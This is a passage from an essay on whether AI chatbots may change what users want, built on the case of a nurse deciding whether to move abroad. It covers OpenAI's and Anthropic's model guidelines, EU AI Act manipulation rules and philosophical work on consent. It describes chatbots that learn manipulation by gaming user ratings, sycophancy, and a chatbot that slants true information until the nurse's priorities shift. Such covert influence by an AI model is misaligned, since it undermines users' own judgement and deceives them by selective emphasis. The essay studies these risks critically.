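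For factual beliefs, Kanwal and Tran suggest measures such as the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and what happens. Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 10% chance that the post includes paid flights home, and it doesn't. Her score is 0.1² = 0.01, where lower is better. If the chatbot invents the flights and convinces her that the chance is 90%, her score rises to 0.9² = 0.81, which breaks the condition.

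It would still allow the AI to tell her true things about careers in Melbourne and nothing else. Each statement would make her beliefs more accurate, but the one-sided selection could lead her to put more weight on her career. The limit on influence would have to prevent that.

### Who sets the limits, and how would they know?

Somebody has to choose the baseline, the budget and the tolerances. Kanwal and Tran describe their conditions as one possible set and do not say who should make the final choice. The outcome of a case could depend on the baseline alone. They suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor instead of with no tutor. They also accept that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Measured against that baseline, a chatbot that left the nurse's adaptive preference unchanged would have no influence,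 but it might not help her.

Measuring preferences may be the harder problem. Nobody can observe the nurse's preferences directly, so the system has to infer them from what she does and says. Kanwal and Tran themselves argue that eliciting a preference helps to form it. If a chatbot asked her every week how much she cares about her career, to check that it wasn't changing her mind, it could change her mind by asking. It would also collect a detailed record of what motivates her, which could help someone manipulate her.

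Developers could avoid some of this by testing the chatbot on volunteers before release, in a randomised trial like the one on value priorities. The trial would give a reasonable estimate of the chatbot's average influence, but not of its influence on an individual user such as the nurse.

Kanwal and Tran also have a good reply on the question of authority. Every chatbot already affects what people want, at least a little, and its developer has decided, perhaps without noticing, how much influence is acceptable. Writing the limits down at least lets other people object to them. Kanwal and Tran would not apply the full model to every product, because systems that remember users and keep talking to them for months need stronger guarantees than those with a small, brief influence.

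### A building code for preferences

In 1999, the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade made a more modest proposal in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*. They argued that asking for a preference is more like architecture than archaeology, because the person asking helps to form the preference. They wanted a code for surveys and other elicitations similar to a building code, which says how to make a house sound but not what it should look like.

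They identified common faults in how people construct preferences, such as looking at a problem too narrowly or avoiding a painful trade-off, and offered guidelines for preventing them. A chatbot following such a code might bring up several of the nurse's aims, include options she hasn't mentioned, such as a shorter secondment, and ask what she would give up for each. It might also ask the same question in different ways to see whether her answer changes. When she asked what she really wants, it would offer to help her work it out, and would treat the result as something they had made together.

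The main advantage of the guidelines over *Constructive Alignment* is that an outsider could check whether a chatbot followed them, for example by reading a transcript to see whether it mentioned a user's family as well as her career. *Constructive Alignment* requires estimating the distance between two paths her preferences might have taken, which depends on things nobody can observe. The guidelines also fit Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments, in which people who faced real trade-offs formed stable preferences fastest.

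But a chatbot could follow a good procedure and still influence the result. The thinking partners in the study by Rahman and colleagues raised considerations on both sides and left the decision to the participant, which is much of what a building code would require. The limits in *Constructive Alignment* are harder to apply, but they directly address the shift in preferences. A developer might sensibly use a code for every conversation and run occasional trials to see what the code misses.

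Following a code also takes time, which is worthwhile when someone asks about moving to Australia but excessive when they ask which film to watch.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values, not just their instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, and defines support for human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

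Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. OpenAI also warns against following instructions only literally or seeking immediate approval. The model should consider how a user might respond to new information or more time to think. For example, if a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

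OpenAI therefore uses idealised preferences to decide what to bring up, but not to decide for the user. The model would offer the nurse some considerations, help her reflect and leave the choice to her. This avoids the most worrying part of Yudkowsky's idea, but the objection about advisers still applies, because a model that chooses considerations based on what it predicts she will conclude can still lead her to that conclusion.

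Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, overlaps with this. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue. Anthropic asks Claude to protect users' ability to reason for themselves, including by "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude". It considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it.

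Claude would presumably help the nurse think and encourage her to reach her own conclusion. But it would also have to judge whether she would endorse relying on it for a decision like this, which is another question about an idealised preference. The study by Cheng and colleagues shows how such a judgement could go wrong. Some donors' behaviour would have suggested that they were happy using AI as an oracle, but they wanted to do so less once they had seen their own records.

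One objection is that two companies should not decide what respect for a person's agency involves. OpenAI's defence is that it wants to decide less. It says its models follow a chain of command, with instructions from the company, from developers who build on its models, and from users. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it says, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

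That is a reasonable argument against a chatbot that overrules the nurse for her own good. It is less convincing about influence, since OpenAI still decides how its models should support her thinking before she gives any instruction. But OpenAI's guidance on agency is a set of defaults, so she could probably insist on a straight verdict. The chatbot would then follow her intent but do less to support her ability to choose for herself. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples in the Spec for having obvious answers, which leaves a model with little guidance for a conflict like this one.

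### What happens to remembered preferences

Users' earlier preferences also reach the chatbot through its memory. The new Spec has a subsection on how the model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a user wants. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, the model should adjust to this context without generalizing too far or overriding the current request, and should use it silently or naturally where possible.

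Conversation is smoother when the chatbot doesn't mention the preferences it has recorded, but the user then has no chance to correct a mistake. If the chatbot has wrongly recorded that the nurse wants to leave Leeds, it could spend weeks choosing job advertisements and advice to match, and she might never find out why. The choice blindness experiments suggest that she might not notice the error even if the chatbot showed her the record. If she formed a preference while talking with the chatbot, it would be safer for the chatbot to tell her when and how she expressed it and ask whether it still holds.

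The Spec guards against one kind of flattery. According to Newsroom America, the model may argue from one point of view if a user asks, but it should not assume a user wants this just because it expects the answer to please them.

### Do the models comply?

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. It has been exploring new training methods to teach them its values and plans to share the results later, so there is little direct evidence about the October version.

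There is more evidence on Claude, but it is no more decisive. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analyses conversations from December 2025, before Anthropic published the constitution, though it may already have been training Claude on similar principles. Severe cases were rare, but milder ones were common enough to show that Claude did not always protect users' independent judgement. Anthropic's later findings on sycophancy in conversations about relationships support the same conclusion. Sycophancy then fell between two versions of Claude Opus, which suggests that a developer can bring a model closer to its stated aims, at least on a fault it has learned to measure.

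One reason for the gap is that a document doesn't train a model by itself. Juggins distinguishes the written specification from the "trainable encoding", which is the data and other material developers use to teach it to the model. In Anthropic's original version of constitutional AI, an early method for training models on written principles, the principles covered only harmlessness, and human rankings still determined what counted as helpful. A company can therefore adopt a norm in public while its training data still rewards whatever people liked. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the reward model seemed to score verdicts higher, which is a sign of such a conflict.

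Outsiders could test compliance by sending a chatbot three versions of the nurse's question: one hinting that she hopes to go, one hinting that she hopes to stay, and one with no hint. A model that supports her agency should raise the same important considerations each time and should not claim to have discovered what she wants. The transcripts would show whether the model had followed its instructions. To learn whether replies that follow them still change people's preferences, researchers could show the replies to undecided people and measure whether their priorities moved.

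## European law on manipulation and the limits of consent

OpenAI and Anthropic can change their own rules about influence at any time, but in the European Union they must also obey the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

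The ban would not protect the nurse in Leeds, because Britain is outside the EU, though it would protect a nurse in Dublin with the same job offer and chatbot.

### What the ban requires

The ban applies to companies that supply AI systems and to organisations that use them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain what else an authority has to show:

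| Element | What it means |
|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal influence, purposeful manipulation that undermines free choice, or deception |
| Distorted behaviour | People make a decision they would not otherwise have made, or the system aims at this |
| Impaired informed decision | The technique substantially reduces their ability to decide for themselves with the relevant information |
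| Significant harm | The decision causes somebody serious physical, psychological, financial or economic harm, or is reasonably likely to |

All of these must hold at once, with a plausible causal link between them. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, partly because it carries the Act's highest fines.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that manipulation can be banned even if nobody intends it. The European Commission notes that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming RLHF. The ban could therefore apply to a chatbot that learned to manipulate people because they rewarded it with a thumbs-up. But the Commission exempts incidental manipulative behaviour if the company has taken suitable precautions against harm.

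Ordinary persuasion remains legal. In the Commission's view, manipulation is mostly covert and often exploits psychological weaknesses. Persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Advertising does not count as manipulation just because its purpose is to make people want things.

Consent can help show that a system is permitted. In one of the Commission's examples, a language-learning system may use subliminal techniques if it discloses them and people freely choose to use the system. Psychological treatment may also use them if the patient gives explicit consent and the treatment follows the law and medical standards.

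Article 5(1)(a) doesn't mention consent, but a newer ban in the same article does. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). People can picture such an image before they agree to it, but it is harder to say what "informed" and "specific" consent would mean for a change in what somebody wants.

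### A chatbot that never lies

Suppose the nurse in Dublin talks to a chatbot about Melbourne every few days for three months. It tells her it is an AI, and everything it says about the job is true. But earlier users gave higher ratings to encouraging answers, so it brings up her career more often than her family. The weight she gives to her career rises from 0.40 to 0.60, which is just enough to make her prefer Melbourne, and she takes the job.

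It is unclear whether the chatbot has used a banned technique. It hasn't told her anything false, although the European Commission notes that in consumer law even accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decisions. She has also read every word, unlike a viewer who misses an image flashed on a screen. But the Commission describes subliminal influence as something people remain unaware of, and they can read every word without noticing how it affects the values they form. One of its examples is misdirection, which draws attention to some content to keep people from noticing other content. An authority could argue that three months of talk about careers fits that description. The company could reply that she was free to bring up her family at any time, and that any bias in the chatbot was incidental.

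To show distortion, the authority would need evidence that the chatbot was likely to have more than a minor effect on decisions like hers. It would not have to prove what she would have done without the chatbot. A randomised trial like the one Rahman and colleagues ran would therefore be useful if it lasted longer and tracked people's decisions. The Commission normally considers the effect on an average member of the group, but lets authorities consider a particular person when the influence is highly personalised.

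Impairment is harder to establish, because the nurse knows as much about both cities as she did before. Only the importance she gives to career and family has changed. The authority could argue that her decision wasn't informed. The Commission's definition of an informed decision includes understanding how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour, and the nurse didn't know that the chatbot tended to make people care more about their careers. If a court gave this part of the definition much weight, companies might have to measure such effects and tell users about them.

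Significant harm is probably the hardest element to show. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, and its guidelines focus mainly on damage to health or finances. A move to Australia is long-lasting and hard to undo, but that doesn't make it harmful to a nurse who is well paid and happy there. She is worse off only by the standards she held three months earlier, and the guidelines don't specify whether those standards or her new ones should count.

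The authority would have a better case if the chatbot had made her so dependent on it that she became seriously depressed. The Commission gives a similar example of a companion app that fosters emotional dependence and might lead to suicidal behaviour. In another example, the ban does not cover a companion chatbot that makes itself more appealing and keeps users more engaged, because it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Changing what someone wants therefore seems legal under Article 5(1)(a) unless it leads to some further harm.

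### Where enforcement stands

The guidelines are the Commission's non-binding interpretation of the ban. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively, according to *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The Commission formally adopted the guidelines in July 2025 and may update them as it gains experience, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025).

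Enforcement has only recently begun in earnest. National authorities are responsible for most of it. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission who their contact point was, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. In August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to inspect general-purpose AI models, order changes and fine their makers. It was also hiring 38 more people, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026). The Commission lists "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks that the rules cover, but the first test of these powers came from incidents at AI labs rather than from a chatbot's influence on what its users want, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026).

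A law that the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026 could cover some gradual influence more easily. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to manipulate consumers or materially distort their economic behaviour. Article 10's main prohibition doesn't mention significant harm. It might not apply to the nurse's move to Melbourne, because the move isn't something she buys from the chatbot's developer. It could apply to her use of the chatbot, since continuing to use a service can be a commercial decision under the proposal.

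The proposal also covers features that encourage compulsive use, including some interactions with AI. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticizes it for mostly requiring companies to provide an off switch. The Commission had considered turning such features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt companies' business models and users' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design wanted these features off unless the user turned them on.

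The default matters more when a feature can change what people want. If a month of use has made the nurse fonder of the chatbot, she has less reason to look for the switch. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken a position on the proposal, so the final rules could differ.

### Three things a user might agree to

An off switch treats people who leave it alone as having accepted the feature. But a person who uses a chatbot could be agreeing to any of three things, and companies have asked about only two of them. The table describes the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude in 2025:

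| What the user might agree to | What the companies asked for |
|---|---|
| Using the service | Acceptance of the terms of use. OpenAI's terms warned users not to treat answers as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice |
| Having conversations used for training | A setting that users could switch off. OpenAI's was on by default. Anthropic began asking users to choose in August 2025, with the switch already set to "on" |
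| Having their preferences changed | Nothing |

OpenAI warns the nurse about mistakes in the answers, but not that a chatbot might change how much she cares about her career while getting every fact right. She could also know that she uses a chatbot but not how much she relies on its judgement, as many of the donors in the study by Cheng and colleagues discovered about themselves.

Users can also agree to training more easily than they might expect. According to OpenAI's help pages in 2025, the company could train on a whole conversation if the user rated an answer in it, even if they had switched training off. So the nurse could opt back in for that conversation by pressing the thumbs-up button.

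Switching training off doesn't protect her from a model that other people's ratings have shaped. Her own rating might also affect the advice given to the next person with an offer abroad, and she can't consent on that person's behalf. A privacy setting controls what happens to her data, so it is the wrong tool for controlling what the chatbot does to her or anyone else.

People can also agree to a conversation without agreeing to its effects. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who had asked for a human but got an AI became more open to choosing an AI next time. They had agreed to take part in a study, which is different from agreeing to have their preferences changed.

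### The circularity argument

A company could add a third checkbox: "I agree that this chatbot may change what I want." There is an argument that ticking it would be worthless, whenever the user did so:

1. A chatbot may change what the nurse wants only if she consents to the change.
2. Her consent counts only if she understands the change, and only if the chatbot did not produce the preference that leads her to consent.
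3. If she consents afterwards, she is judging the change by the preferences it gave her. The chatbot has helped to produce her consent.
4. If she consents beforehand, the chatbot has not yet influenced her, but she can't foresee how it will change her.
5. If she consents partway through, she has some of each problem.
6. She therefore cannot give consent that counts at any point, and the chatbot may not change what she wants.

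The earlier calculation with career and family weights shows how much the timing can matter. The nurse would refuse a change that sends her to Melbourne if she judged it by her original weights, because the move is then a loss of 1.2 points. Once her weights have changed, she would thank the chatbot for the same move, because she now counts it as a gain of 0.9 points.

The conclusion follows if all the earlier steps are true. Philosophers have written a good deal about steps 3 and 4, mostly before chatbots could hold a conversation, and their work only partly supports the argument.

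### Agreeing to a change in advance

Step 4 resembles a problem the philosopher L. A. Paul described in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned without having them, and also change what they care about most. Paul's example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted and say they love it. But you can't know what being a vampire is like for you until you are one, and by then you will value what vampires value. Paul thinks having a first child is a real choice of this kind.

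The usual way to make a rational choice is to estimate how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. Paul argues that people can't do this for a transformative experience, because they can't know in advance what its value would be for them. They can still choose it because they want to find out who they would become.

Richard Pettigrew and others have replied that people can use evidence from those who have already made the same choice. If nine out of ten similar nurses were glad they moved to Australia, the nurse has some evidence about how she is likely to feel, even if she can't imagine life there. This reply works less well for the vampires, because their approval might only show that becoming a vampire makes people approve of it.

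Moving to Melbourne might be transformative in Paul's sense, but an evening with a chatbot probably isn't. The nurse can easily imagine caring slightly more about her career, since she has probably had weeks when she did. Step 4 is therefore weak for small changes. It is stronger for a companion that somebody talks to every day for years, because changes that are each easy to imagine may add up to one that isn't. Paul's alternative also depends on people knowing that they face a choice. Someone who is offered the chance to become a vampire knows this, but a person who opens a chatbot to ask about visas doesn't know that the conversation could change her priorities.

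### Approving of a change afterwards

Research on adaptive preferences, which people have fitted to their circumstances, deals with the problem in step 3. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster took his main example from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster objected to the way this preference forms without the fox noticing or choosing it, unlike when a person deliberately trains herself to want less. He also suggested a sign that helps tell adaptation from learning. If the fox wants the grapes again once they are within reach, he had only adapted, whereas someone who has tasted them and found them sour will keep refusing them.

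Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), argued that a preference can't be judged only by how it formed. Adjusting to what they can't have is often good for people, as when they give up a childhood ambition. Nussbaum asks whether people have real opportunities for the central parts of a decent life, including health, education and control over their surroundings. She describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had not objected to their lack of clean water. After a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation, they began to demand clean water.

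Those women's approval of the programme rests on preferences that it helped to give them. Under step 2, their approval wouldn't count, and neither would the approval of anyone who is glad to have been educated. This is a strong reason to think step 2 is too strict. Approval that results from a change can be some evidence in favour of the change, but it can't be the only evidence.

Nussbaum would probably be satisfied with the case of a nurse who is happy in Melbourne, because the nurse still has work, friends and the money to come home. Elster might be more suspicious, because the chatbot changed her priorities without her noticing. Her wish to move isn't strictly an adaptive preference, since the chatbot didn't stop her from staying in Leeds. The term fits better when someone has nobody to talk to in the evenings and comes to prefer a chatbot to people.

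Elster's sign suggests how to check both cases. The lonely person could spend time with people who listen well and see whether they still prefer the chatbot. The nurse could learn how the chatbot tends to influence people, stop using it for a month and then decide again. If she still wants to go, her approval deserves more weight than it did on the night of the conversation. Her approval still would not settle the matter, because a change can last even if it wasn't good for the person.

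### Students, patients and sisters

People agree to education and therapy partly because they expect to change. A student starting a philosophy degree can't know which of her opinions will change, and nobody thinks the university has wronged her when some do. She has agreed to a kind of influence, with a known purpose and method, rather than to a particular result. The same applies to the Commission's language-learning example.

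The nurse could give similar consent to a chatbot. She might allow it to question her assumptions about work but not to argue for either city. For her consent to be informed, the company would have to know which way its chatbot tends to push people. The company could tell her, for example, that people tend to rate achievement somewhat higher right after talking through a decision with the chatbot. Rahman and colleagues have shown that companies could measure this.

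The comparison with therapy is limited, though, because a patient usually comes wanting to change, and her therapist has professional duties towards her. Most people who ask a chatbot about a job want help with the job. They haven't asked it to try to change their priorities, and a line in the terms of use would not make their question such a request.

Consent to a kind of influence is also safer if people can withdraw it. The nurse can stop using the chatbot whenever she likes, but that won't restore her old priorities, and she may no longer want them back. Deleting her account might not undo what a model has learned from her ratings. She would be better protected if, before she started, she wrote down what mattered to her and arranged to go through it with her sister a month later.

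The nurse's sister poses a problem for step 1, because she has been shaping what the nurse wants for thirty years without asking permission. Friends and advertising do the same. If all influence on people's preferences needed consent, ordinary life would be impossible. Step 1 is more plausible if it covers only some kinds of influence, so the argument depends on whether a chatbot's influence differs enough from a sister's to need permission.

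### What might make AI different

Suppose 100,000 people a year face a decision as close as the nurse's. Their friends and relatives encourage some to go and others to stay, so much of this influence cancels out. If they all consult the same chatbot and it persuades an extra 2% to go, 2,000 more people will go. The three chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested all moved people's priorities in the same direction, so such an effect is plausible.

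But television has reached millions of people at once for decades. Scale also doesn't affect whether the nurse's own consent is valid, because the chatbot would influence her in the same way if she were its only user. Scale is a better argument for having regulators measure a chatbot's average influence, since no individual can consent to those 2,000 departures on everyone's behalf.

A sister's advice is far more personal than a chatbot's. The UK trial and Google DeepMind's five-day study gave mixed evidence on whether personalisation makes AI more influential.

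Personalisation matters more because it hides the influence from other people. Anyone can see a television advert and complain about it, but the nurse's conversation is private, and she can't tell whether the chatbot would have answered someone with a different profile differently. If it leans towards careers, she can't detect this from her own conversations, though the company could by comparing thousands. Neither friends nor mass advertising work this way, which is a good reason to require companies to look for such patterns and publish them.

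**Commercial interest.** The sister isn't neutral either. She may want the nurse to stay so that she doesn't have to look after their mother alone, but the nurse knows this and can allow for it. The chatbot's developer usually has no reason to care whether the nurse moves, unless a recruiter is paying it, but it does have a reason to want her to keep using the chatbot. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that people can enjoy a service without wanting companies to keep testing ways to make them use it for longer than they intended.

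Commercial interest is therefore a stronger objection when a chatbot changes how much people want to rely on it than when it changes where they want to live. It is also easier to get informed consent for changes in reliance, because the company can measure the likely direction of the change and warn people before they start. Shi and colleagues propose such a warning about emotional support. A user who read it and carried on would know more about what she was agreeing to than one who had only accepted the terms.
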